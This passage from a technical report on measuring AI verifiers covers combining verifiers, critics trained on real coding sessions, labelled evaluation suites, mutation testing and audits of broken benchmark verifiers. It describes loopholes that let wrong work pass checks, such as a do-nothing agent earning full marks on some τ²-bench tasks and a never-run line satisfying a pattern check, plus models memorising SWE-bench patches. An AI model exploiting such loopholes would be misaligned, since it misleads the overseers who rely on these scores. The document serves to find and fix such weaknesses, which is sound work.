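Dividing this by the excess agreement of i and j gives (1 − 2a)·(tₖ − fₖ). Together with the pairwise equations, this also determines a, so even the small labelled set is unnecessary.

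The division also gives a test of independence. The result should be the same for verifier k whichever two partners i and j are used. If it varies a lot, the verifiers share errors. FUSE uses this in three stages:

1. It adjusts the threshold at which each verifier's score counts as an acceptance, and looks for thresholds that make the variation as small as possible.
2. It estimates a and each verifier's t and f from the resulting verdicts.
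3. It calculates the probability that each candidate is correct from every triple of verifiers, averages these probabilities, and uses them as provisional labels to fit a weighted combination of the original scores. The system returns the candidate that this combination ranks highest.

Averaging over triples avoids the much stronger assumption that all verifiers err independently. The 2015 method makes that assumption in its last step, and it did worse than a plain average in seven of the ten settings Lee and colleagues tried.

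FUSE can estimate the rates separately for each question, which helps when a verifier is good at algebra and poor at chemistry. But if every candidate for a question is wrong, a(1 − a) is 0 and the formula predicts no excess agreement, so any excess agreement that appears comes from shared errors or chance.

Lee and colleagues ran both systems on Weaver's original data, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and 100 answers per question. Weaver received labels for 5% of the questions. All figures are percentages.

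| Benchmark | First answer | Majority vote | Plain average of verifiers | Weaver | FUSE | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.9 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 49.5 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| MMLU, college questions | 82.6 | 84.1 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 74.4 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 |

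The two systems score almost the same, so the labels gave Weaver little advantage here. The rerun also corrects Weaver's published GPQA Diamond score from 72.1% to 64.1%. The original table probably confused GPQA Diamond with the full GPQA set, because its figures for the first answer, majority vote and pass@100 match Lee and colleagues' figures for the full set. With the corrected score, Weaver's average across the four benchmarks falls to about 85.7%, slightly below o3-mini's.

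The plain average is also much stronger than Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results suggest. They averaged the ten top reward models on a public ranking and got 69.1% over the four benchmarks. Lee and colleagues put the scores of all the verifiers on a common scale before averaging, which gives about 82.4%. Learned weights therefore add about three points to this rescaled average, compared with eighteen over Saad-Falcon and colleagues' average.

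Labels from the wrong kind of question can make results worse. On a mixture of all five benchmarks, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and labels from GPQA only, Weaver scored 58.4%, compared with 64.2% for the plain average and 65.2% for FUSE.

On harder questions, combining verifiers helped much less. Lee and colleagues drew 50 answers from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many fields. They kept only questions with at least one correct answer, so perfect selection would score 100%. The first answer was right on 52.1% of questions. Selecting answers with Weaver scored 51.2%, with FUSE 54.3%, and with the best single verifier, GPT-5.2, 53.5%. Four of the stronger verifiers tended to make the same errors, so combining them could cancel few of those errors.

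On 123 olympiad problems, nine open verifiers were about equally good and erred almost independently. Their plain average scored 63.8%, the same as FUSE, while the best single verifier scored 59.7%. Someone whose verifiers are about equally good and make different errors can start with the average and may never need a more elaborate method.

### Learning from real coding sessions

All these results rely on questions with known answers. A programmer working with a coding agent rarely has a known answer to check against, and the request may change along the way. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier, which they call a critic, on sessions with the open-source coding agent OpenHands.

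The sessions were divided into segments. Each segment starts with a user's message, includes everything the agent does in response, and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. The data contain 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations.

The main label is code survival, the share of lines written in a segment that remain in the final merged version of the change. If the agent adds 40 lines and 30 of them remain, survival is 0.75. The team could calculate this for only 5,349 segments, about 4%, because it had to trace each saved change back to the segment that produced it. A coarser label, whether the project accepted the whole change, was available for 6%.

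To learn from the remaining segments, the team defined 24 features that a reader can judge from the session. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, including its tone and whether the user asks the agent to undo the work. The last two distinguish outside technical failures from those the agent caused. OpenAI's o3 model labelled every segment for these features without seeing whether the code survived.

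Wang and colleagues then trained a critic with 4 billion parameters on both tasks together. It learned to predict the features on all training segments, and success on those with an outcome label. The best version counted a segment as successful only if all its code survived. The critic takes about one second per segment, while o3 takes 17. It reads at most 64,000 tokens and drops the beginning of longer segments, which can include the user's request.

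Code survival is an imperfect measure of correctness. A bug that nobody notices survives, and good code disappears if the user changes their mind. The two also have different predictors. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems with tests, attempts with too little testing succeeded 21 points less often. In real sessions, the difference was one point. A request to undo the work was a better sign of failure there, as sessions with one succeeded 13 points less often.

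### What an AUC of 0.69 permits

The team measured each critic by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks had an AUC of 0.45 for code survival and 0.48 for whether the project accepted the change. The critic trained on code survival and the 24 features had an AUC of 0.69.

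Most of that improvement came from the real sessions, since training on code survival without the features already gave an AUC of 0.65. The definition of success mattered more than the features. When the team counted any segment with at least half its code surviving as a success, AUC fell to 0.54 even with the features.

An AUC of 0.69 means that the critic ranks a success above a failure about seven times in ten. This is useful for deciding what to review first, but not for accepting code without review. At the threshold the team reports, the critic accepts 87% of successful segments, and 60% of the segments it accepts are successful. Out of 100 segments, about 54 are successful, and the critic accepts about 47 of those along with 31 of the 46 failures. About 15 of the 22 segments it rejects are failures, so it is reasonable to look more closely at a rejected segment. An acceptance only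 raises the chance that a segment is successful from about 54% to 60%.

AUC also doesn't measure how well a critic picks among attempts at the same task, because it compares segments from different tasks. A critic could get a high AUC just by recognising easy requests. On SWE-bench, the critic trained only on benchmark tasks had an AUC of 0.59, yet it chose worse attempts than random selection did.

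For that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made four attempts at each of 500 tasks. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the best critic picked a successful attempt from the eight 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Over what appear to be all 500 tasks, the critic succeeded 77.8% of the time and a random choice 73.2%.

Much of this gain may come from the critic telling the two models apart. The critic beat random choice by 14.8 points when the four attempts came from both models, but by only 3.9 points when they all came from Sonnet and 2.6 when they all came from Opus. Someone who samples repeatedly from a single model should expect a gain closer to the smaller figures.

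Wang and colleagues also tried early stopping, in which the system accepts the first attempt that scores above 0.5. This took an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight, with a reported gain of 17.7 points over random choice. The accuracy gain is harder to interpret than the reduction in attempts, because the critic trained only on benchmark tasks also gained 12.9 points from early stopping, even though its choices among all eight attempts were worse than random. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes the critic as the first of several layers of checks, and the company's command-line tool lets users set their own acceptance threshold.

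## Assembling the evaluation suite that tests the verifier

Developers can measure a verifier's t and f only on candidates they already know to be correct or wrong. An evaluation suite is a set of these candidates, each with a trusted label. The five median functions, one correct and four wrong, are a tiny suite. A suite for real use needs many more tasks, and most of the work is getting the labels right.

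### Tasks and candidates

The tasks should come from the work that the verifier will check. A company that wants to check an assistant's changes to its own code can draw past requests at random from its logs, including vague and trivial ones. Benchmark tasks can be a poor substitute. In Wang and colleagues' data, too little testing was a sign of failure on SWE-bench but hardly at all in real sessions, so a verifier that penalised missing tests could do well on the benchmark and be almost useless in practice.

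For each task, developers collect candidate outputs from the generator they plan to deploy, using the same prompts and tools. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch fewer of the errors that stronger generators make, so candidates from an older, weaker model can make a verifier look better than it is. A suite for testing selection also needs several candidates per task, some correct and some wrong, so that a verifier can't score well just by recognising easy tasks.

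A random sample from a good generator gives little information about f. If 95% of the generator's functions are correct, a sample of 200 contains only about ten wrong ones. Developers can add more wrong candidates, both obviously wrong ones, such as an empty file, and nearly correct ones. They should score these separately from the random sample because the added errors may be easier or harder to catch than the generator's own.

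### Labels from an independent source

If the same model labels the candidates and judges them, it can make the same mistake in both steps, and that mistake counts as agreement. The labels have to come from another source, such as a much more thorough set of tests, a proof checker or people.

Annotators need a written definition of success before they start labeling. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite for testing verifiers that judge agents operating websites. An attempt counted as successful if a reasonable user would consider the task done. Under the team's guidelines, rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable, but buying a warranty nobody asked for is not. Such rules change many labels. When the team applied its guidelines to 30 attempts that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successful, it judged eight to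 be failures.

Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators to label 106 of the attempts in the suite, with at least two annotators per attempt. The annotators first practised on ten attempts with known labels. They then judged each attempt without seeing the verifier's verdict. Afterwards, they read the verdict and its reasons and said whether they agreed. The majority decided the label, and a third annotator broke ties.

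The team measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the verifier accepts a share p of the candidates and a share q have the label "correct", chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are labeled correct and a verifier accepts all 100. It agrees with 90% of the labels, but chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0 on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

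In the blind stage, κ between the verifier and the annotators was 0.39. After the annotators saw the verdicts, κ rose to 0.63 and the verifier's measured t rose from 0.38 to 0.65, although the verifier hadn't changed. The annotators had reversed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier pointed out a problem they had missed. Many of these reversals are probably real corrections, because a mistake may be visible in only one of many screenshots, but annotators may also defer to a confident explanation. It is safer to keep the blind labels and have someone else settle each disagreement from the evidence. That person should also recheck some cases where the annotators and the verifier agreed, to catch errors they share.

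Even careful annotators disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. Rosset and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.53 to 0.57, and the verifier agreed with their combined labels at 0.58. A suite with such labels can show that a verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but not that it judges better than they do.

A small audit can use the same blinding. For *ANCHOR* (2026), a method that produces training data for agents that use graphical interfaces, annotators judged 100 attempts without seeing the verifier's predictions and agreed with it on 87. Such an audit should include attempts that the verifier rejected, because accepted attempts alone can't show how many correct ones it rejects.

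### Wrong candidates that look right

One way to get a plausible wrong candidate is to plant a single error in a correct one, such as making the median function return the upper of the two middle numbers instead of their average. Software engineers call the altered program a mutant and have long used mutants to test their tests. Some changes are harmless, though, such as making the median function sort the list from largest to smallest, which still gives the right answer. Labelling every altered program "wrong" would therefore put false labels in the suite.

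*Test vs Mutant* (2026) limits each mutant to one changed line. It relies on an old claim in software testing, that tests sensitive enough to catch every simple error will also catch more complex ones. This assumption is reasonable for tests that run the code but less convincing for a learned verifier, which may catch an odd line in one program and still accept another whose whole approach is wrong.

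Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, had language models write errors that existing tests would miss. Each model received a short Python problem, a correct solution and the problem's few basic tests, and had to add a subtle bug to the solution so that it still passed all of them. A much larger set of tests then checked whether the altered solution was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 144 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but on only 20 when it couldn't see the basic tests. A conventional tool that makes mechanical edits produced 2,841 altered programs, of which only 126 passed the basic tests and failed the larger set. Allowing Gemini up to two retries after a failure raised its successes from 144 to 161.

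The larger set of tests also missed some bugs. On HumanEval and a second benchmark, 65 of Gemini's mutants passed it, and one of the researchers reviewed them by hand. Nine were harmless changes, and seven depended on something the task left open, such as which value to keep when merged dictionaries share a key. The other 49 contained real bugs, and the team would have labelled them "correct" if it had treated a pass on the larger set as proof of correctness.

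The measured f depends heavily on which errors developers plant. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that test suites written by language models caught 71% of conventional mutants on average but only 40% of more realistic ones written by an agent, which gives an f of 0.29 for the conventional mutants and 0.60 for the realistic ones. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) aims for realism by using 130,000 real bugs and their fixes. For a piece of correct code, the method searches for similar repaired code so that the model can imitate the bug that was fixed.

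Developers can also collect the generator's own mistakes by looking for outputs that pass a thin check and fail a thorough one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests in SWE-bench and reports that about one in five patches that had counted as solutions are wrong. Logic errors account for 46% of the wrong patches. Another 29% are incomplete fixes, in which the agent repaired the reported case but missed related places in the code. A one-line mutant would rarely resemble an incomplete fix, but developers could approximate one by removing part of a correct patch.

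Neither method gives a fair test of the thin check. Every wrong candidate in such a collection passed that check, so the check's f would be 1 by construction. Comparing the thin check with another verifier on this collection would be just as unfair.

### The five gates in Veritas

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coding agent writes verifiers for tasks that have none. To test these verifiers, the team needed labelled candidates for tasks that already had an official verifier, the one released with the benchmark. Official verifiers can be wrong, so the team used their verdicts as labels only after a series of checks, which it calls gates.

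The team usually made candidates by altering a reference solution supplied with the task. The verifier must pass the reference and fail an attempt that does nothing. Removing a step or slightly changing one value should produce a near-miss, which the verifier must also fail. Adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup, produces a correct candidate that differs from the reference, and the verifier must pass it. In one banking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the team took an agent's successful conversation and removed the call that recorded the customer's identity check. The customer still gives her date of birth in the dialogue, so the conversation looks fine, but the bank's database has no record of the check.

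The five gates are:

1. **The official verifier accepts the reference.** If it doesn't, the reference is wrong, the verifier is too strict or the environment is broken. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 33 of 66 tasks failed this gate. The team attributed this to its own setup and excluded those tasks without counting them as defects.
2. **The verifier accepts some candidates and rejects others.** This catches a verifier that always gives the same verdict. On 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the reference leaves the database unchanged and the verifier checks nothing else, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.
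3. **Deleting any one check from the verifier changes the verdict on some candidate.** This catches a gap in the suite, where no candidate depends on a particular check.
4. **A person examines every verdict that contradicts the intended label.** This separates faulty candidates from faults in the verifier, and nobody may simply drop the awkward cases.
5. **Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.** This catches tests whose result depends on chance or timing. The team excluded two SWE-bench tasks for this reason.

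The median tests show how the third gate works. If a programmer deletes the test on 4, 1, 3, 2, the second and third functions pass, so the suite detects the deletion. Deleting the test on 3, 1, 2 changes no results, because the first function also fails the remaining test. To detect that the first test is missing or broken, the suite needs another wrong candidate, such as a function that always averages two neighbouring numbers from the sorted list. That function returns the correct 2.5 for the second list but 1.5 for the first, so only the first test rejects it.

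The fourth gate made a large difference on Terminal-Bench. The team made 133 candidates by cutting the reference script short or damaging one of its output files, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. On closer examination, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, often because the cut had no effect. The other ten violated a requirement the tests didn't check. Labelling every altered candidate "wrong" would have produced 34 false labels, and trusting the tests would have produced ten.

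Zhang and colleagues applied all five gates to τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reviewed SWE-bench problems. They applied only the first, second and fourth gates to Terminal-Bench and its scientific counterpart, TB-Science, so they did not test whether verdicts on those two benchmarks were stable or whether the candidates covered every check. Passing the gates shows only that a verifier separates the candidates the team built, and a real agent may fail in ways the team did not anticipate.

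### How well Veritas's verifiers agreed with the labels

The coding agent in Veritas sees the task and its starting environment but neither a reference solution nor any candidate. On most benchmarks, it also gets a list of the evidence the verifier will receive and nine principles for writing checks. For tasks where the verifier can read the evaluated agent's messages, the coding agent can also search a library of 19,603 rules, for example on airline baggage. The principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Without them, the coding agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct candidates, and its κ fell from 0.787 to 0.250. With none of the three aids, it scored 0.563.

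Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven other harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. All eight used the same model, GLM-5.2. The table gives κ, with a missing verdict counted as an error.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 |
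| TB-Science | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 |

Veritas leads in every row, but only by a small margin. Two runs of the same rival harness on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead there. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks that gave usable results. The evidence that the harness matters in general is stronger, since κ on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 among the seven rivals.

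On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the altered candidates that the official tests had also rejected. They were therefore too strict far more often than too lenient. A single κ would not show this, which is a good reason to record each candidate's type. Some of the apparent strictness may come from the labels, because a verifier that correctly rejects a candidate the official tests wrongly accept is still marked wrong.

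### Defects in official verifiers

The official verifiers more often erred in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues audited the verifiers of six benchmarks and counted a defect only after running a candidate that demonstrated it.

| Benchmark | Official verifier | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | A program for each task | 82 | 27 accept a wrong candidate or reject a correct one |
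| τ²-bench | Mainly a comparison of databases | 146 | 33 accept a near-miss, and on 24 more an attempt that does nothing passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | Hand-written tests | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference patch with one part removed |
| MCP-Atlas | One language model for all tasks | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench | Tests of the final files | 33 | 6 accept an output that violates a requirement |
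| TB-Science | Tests of the final files | 39 | 3 accept an output that violates a requirement |

One verifier in Agents' Last Exam checks a statistical analysis by searching the script for five text patterns. A single line that never runs can satisfy all five, so the verifier accepted a solution that had replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers. Another verifier compares five totals from a set of processed transactions but not the customer for each one, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer".

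For this benchmark, a language model read each verifier's code and reported 723 possible defects in total. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 remained. The team could run counterexamples for 70 of those, which confirmed 36 and refuted two. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the team's environment. Models can evidently find real faults in a verifier, but developers shouldn't change a label based on an untested report.

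### What OpenAI's audits found in SWE-bench

Expert review doesn't guarantee good labels either. To build SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems screened by three software engineers and kept 500. Each problem pairs a bug report or feature request from an open-source project with the tests that accompanied the project's own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that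 appears nowhere in the problem description, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, and the other 362 may contain more. Choosing problems this way also favours finding tests that reject correct code, because they make a problem look hard. A problem whose tests accept wrong code would look solved and so would not have been among the 138. Zhang and colleagues report that Yu, Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that 26 of the 500 problems had tests that accepted wrong patches.

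Such flaws distort the results for any verifier tested against these labels. Suppose a suite labels 50 candidates "wrong", but ten of them are correct patches that failed an overly strict test. A perfect verifier accepts those ten, so its measured f is 0.2 instead of 0. A developer who responds by making the verifier stricter will cause it to reject correct patches.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each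 flagged task, forming their own judgement before reading the automated analysis and passing disagreements on for further review. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main issue for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group fully reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the real share of broken tasks could be above 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two results are compatible, because a task whose tests check too little is broken but can still be solved. Leaving out the tasks where that was the main issue lowers OpenAI's figures to about 23–25%.

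### Holding part of the suite back

Developers usually adjust a verifier many times, rewriting its prompt or moving its threshold after each look at the results. Some of the improvement will be specific to the candidates they looked at, so they should set part of the suite aside at the start and use it only for the final measurement. They should split the suite by task, because two candidates for the same task often share a mistake.

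Zhang and colleagues divided their tasks into three parts: one to look for improvements to Veritas, one to decide whether to keep them, and one for testing. An automatic filter rejected any change that named a particular task or benchmark. Only four of 32 rounds led to a lasting change. However, the published scores for τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified come from the first two parts, which the team had used to design the system. The team added Terminal-Bench and TB-Science after fixing the design, so the scores there are a better guide to performance on new tasks. Those scores are lower, but the benchmarks may simply be harder.

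Rosset and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. They developed their verifier on 140 attempts labelled by their own experts, and its f on those was 0.01. On the 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators, it was 0.08. The tasks and annotators also differed, so tuning may explain only part of the increase. When the team later had an AI agent rewrite the verifier's prompts from scratch, a second agent checked each version for memorised test examples.

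A held-back set on a public website may still end up in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified, and all three could reproduce some of the reference patches or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A learned verifier trained on the same material might recognise a reference patch without being able to judge an unfamiliar one. The final test should therefore use private tasks, preferably ones written or logged after the models' training data ends.

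## Deciding whether the verifier is accurate enough to use

Developers first run the verifier on the held-back candidates and compare its verdicts with the labels. They should report t and f separately, because a single score can hide the rate that matters. Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, is the most misleading single score when most candidates are correct. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, 90 of them correct, a verifier that accepted everything matched 90% of the labels. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would also match 90%.

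Balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − f, gives correct and wrong candidates equal weight. The first verifier scores 50% and the second 90%. Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can still differ greatly in accepted accuracy. For example, a verifier with t = 0.95 and f = 0.15 and another with t = 0.85 and f = 0.05 both score 90%. If the generator is right 5% of the time, accepted accuracy is 25% with the f = 0.15 verifier and 47% with the f = 0.05 verifier.

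### Ranking and calibration

Best-of-N selection doesn't use the acceptance threshold, so the verifier only has to score a correct candidate above the wrong ones for the same task. To measure this, developers can pair each correct candidate with each wrong one within a task and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the correct one scores higher. They should then average these fractions over tasks, so that a task with many candidates doesn't dominate.

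A verifier that ranks pairs of candidates accurately can still be poor at picking the best of many. Suppose a task has one correct candidate and nine wrong ones, and the verifier has a 90% chance of ranking the correct candidate above any given wrong one. If the nine comparisons were independent, the correct candidate would come first only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The real figure is usually higher because all nine comparisons involve the same correct candidate. It's safer to measure directly how often the top-ranked candidate is correct across tasks, and to compare that with random choice.

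A verifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. To test this, developers group candidates by score and compare each group's average score with the share that is correct. If 100 candidates average 0.8 and only 62 are correct, the verifier is overconfident by 18 percentage points in that range. This test needs a random sample of the generator's outputs, because wrong candidates added to the suite lower the share that is correct. Poor calibration misleads users who see the score and can make a system stop drawing candidates too early.

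### How much a small sample can establish

Suppose a suite contains 200 wrong candidates and the verifier accepts five. The measured f is 2.5%, but another 200 candidates could easily have produced two acceptances or nine. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's method, a standard choice for small rates, keeps every f for which

|0.025 − f| ≤ 1.96·√(f(1 − f)/200)

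and the interval runs from about 1.1% to 5.7%.

Accepted accuracy varies widely across that range, even though the range looks narrow. With a = 0.05 and t = 0.9, accepted accuracy is 65% at the measured f, 82% at the lower end of the interval and 45% at the upper end. Even with 200 labelled mistakes, the developers can't tell whether most accepted outputs are right. Uncertainty about t matters much less. At the measured f, raising t from 0.85 to 0.94 increases accepted accuracy only from 64% to 66%.

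A verifier that accepts no wrong candidates in a test may still have an f above 0. If f were 3/n, the verifier would have about a 5% chance of accepting none of n wrong candidates, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³. Zero acceptances therefore give an upper bound on f of about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 candidates. Establishing an accepted accuracy of 95% with the 5% generator requires f to be below about 0.25%, which takes about 1,200 wrong candidates with no acceptances. If the generator is right half the time, f can be as high as 4.7%, and 64 wrong candidates with no acceptances are enough.

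Both calculations assume that each candidate is an independent test. Candidates for the same task often share a mistake, and a verifier that misses it once will probably miss it again. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, tested how well their verifiers choose among proofs with a set of 864 labelled proofs, but the proofs answer only 18 competition problems, 48 for each. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

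n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the number of candidates per task and ρ is the correlation between the verifier's errors on the same task. If ρ were 0.2, the 864 proofs would be worth about 83 independent ones.

The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many tasks as the suite.
2. Include all the candidates for each task, as many times as the task came up.
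3. Calculate f, or any other measure, on this sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the 200 wrong candidates come from 40 tasks, five for each, and all five accepted ones belong to one task. The suite then contains one independent failure in 40 rather than five in 200. If each task counts as one observation, Wilson's interval widens to between 0.4% and 13%, and accepted accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 91%. If the verifier accepts no wrong candidates, resampling can't produce an interval, because every new sample also has no errors. A cautious developer then uses the number of tasks as n in the 3/n rule.

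The labels need the same scrutiny. Yang and colleagues had language models label their training proofs and had people audit samples from each batch. In the last round, people had to agree with at least 90% of the labels in a sample of at least 30 proofs. Yang and colleagues calculate that 27 agreements out of 30 give 90% confidence that the true agreement rate is above 79.1%, which they consider acceptable for large-scale training. That would be far too loose for a suite meant to measure an f of 2.5%, because the labelling errors could outnumber the verifier's.

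### Whether suite scores predict usefulness

A precise measurement of a verifier's accuracy is useful only if it predicts how well the verifier will perform in use. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) studied models that judge competition programs without running them. They consider accuracy at choosing between two candidates easy to measure but only weakly predictive of later performance, partly because it reveals little about how the verifier handles nearly correct candidates. For best-of-N, they prefer to test the verifier by having it pick from a longer list. They cite a 2025 result by Wen and colleagues that accuracy on longer lists is a better predictor, although the correlation is still weak.

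Each of their lists holds two to five programs by the same generator, exactly one of which passes all the tests. Random guessing would pick the correct program 32% of the time. Their best verifier, with 14 billion parameters, picked it 88% of the time when the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests, but only 67% of the time when they passed 70–90%. A developer whose evaluation suite contains mostly crude mistakes would measure an accuracy of around 88% but might get only around 67% in use.

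Missing verdicts can also distort a comparison. One small verifier in the study gave a readable answer in only 43% of cases. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues counted missing answers as errors, it did worse than guessing. Their other measure leaves out unreadable answers and compares the verifier's full ranking of a list with the true order. On that measure, it ranked the hardest lists better than any other verifier of its size. The suite should count a missing verdict as an error because it is a failure in use.

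The strongest published correlation comes from using verifiers in training. For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 18 experts label 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. A solution counted as correct only if both its answer and its derivation were right. The team then trained two small models by reinforcement learning, with a verifier's approval as the reward, and repeated the training with different verifiers. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are averages over seven benchmarks.

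| Verifier | Accuracy on PRIME | 8B model after training | 14B model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| Math-Verify (not in the fit) | 65.9 | 35.0 | 39.1 |

A straight line through the first five rows accounts for nearly all the variation in the trained models' scores, with an R² of 0.937 for the 8B model and 0.920 for the 14B model. But each fit uses only five verifiers. A standard approximation, which is rough for so few points, gives a 95% interval of about 0.35 to nearly 1 for the 8B model and about 0.25 to nearly 1 for the 14B model. The fits also leave out Math-Verify, a rule-based program that compares final answers. Including it lowers R² to about 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.85 for the 14B model.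 Math-Verify had the lowest accuracy on PRIME, but the 8B model trained with it scored higher than those trained with CompassVerifier and Qwen3-4B.

The definition of "correct" seems to matter as much as the number of candidates. CompassVerifier was more accurate than either Qwen3 model on final answers alone, so a test suite labelled by final answers would have ranked it above them. But it was the worst of the five verifiers for training. It accepted 95% of solutions that reached the right answer by a flawed derivation, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 54%.

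PRIME gives only indirect evidence about selection and none about feedback to people. Scores from unsuitable tasks may have no predictive value. For example, OpenHands critics trained only on benchmarks did no better than chance on real coding sessions. The safest way to predict how well selection will work is to have the intended generator produce N candidates for each held-out task and the verifier choose one.

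### Written proofs as a test case

Proofs in ordinary prose are hard for a learned verifier to judge because no answer key covers the argument and one gap can invalidate several pages. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced VerifierBench, a set of 888 proofs written by language models at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Experts judged each proof and located its errors. VerifierBench is unrelated to Li and colleagues' VerifyBench. It excludes proofs that a smaller model could easily judge, so verifiers' error rates on typical proofs are probably lower.

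Its main score is the harmonic mean of t and 1 − f, which the team calls Balanced F1:

Balanced F1 = 2·t·(1 − f) / (t + 1 − f)

One version counts only the verdict. A stricter version also requires the verifier's reasons to match the experts' analysis, as judged by another language model. The table gives both as percentages for five of the eleven models.

| Verifier | t | f | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
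|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 26.7 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 33.1 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

On the stricter version, the best models mostly score between 60 and 65. Their main weakness is accepting invalid proofs. If half of a generator's proofs are valid, about 75% of the ones GPT-5.5 approves are valid, compared with only about 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. Models released since then may well do better.

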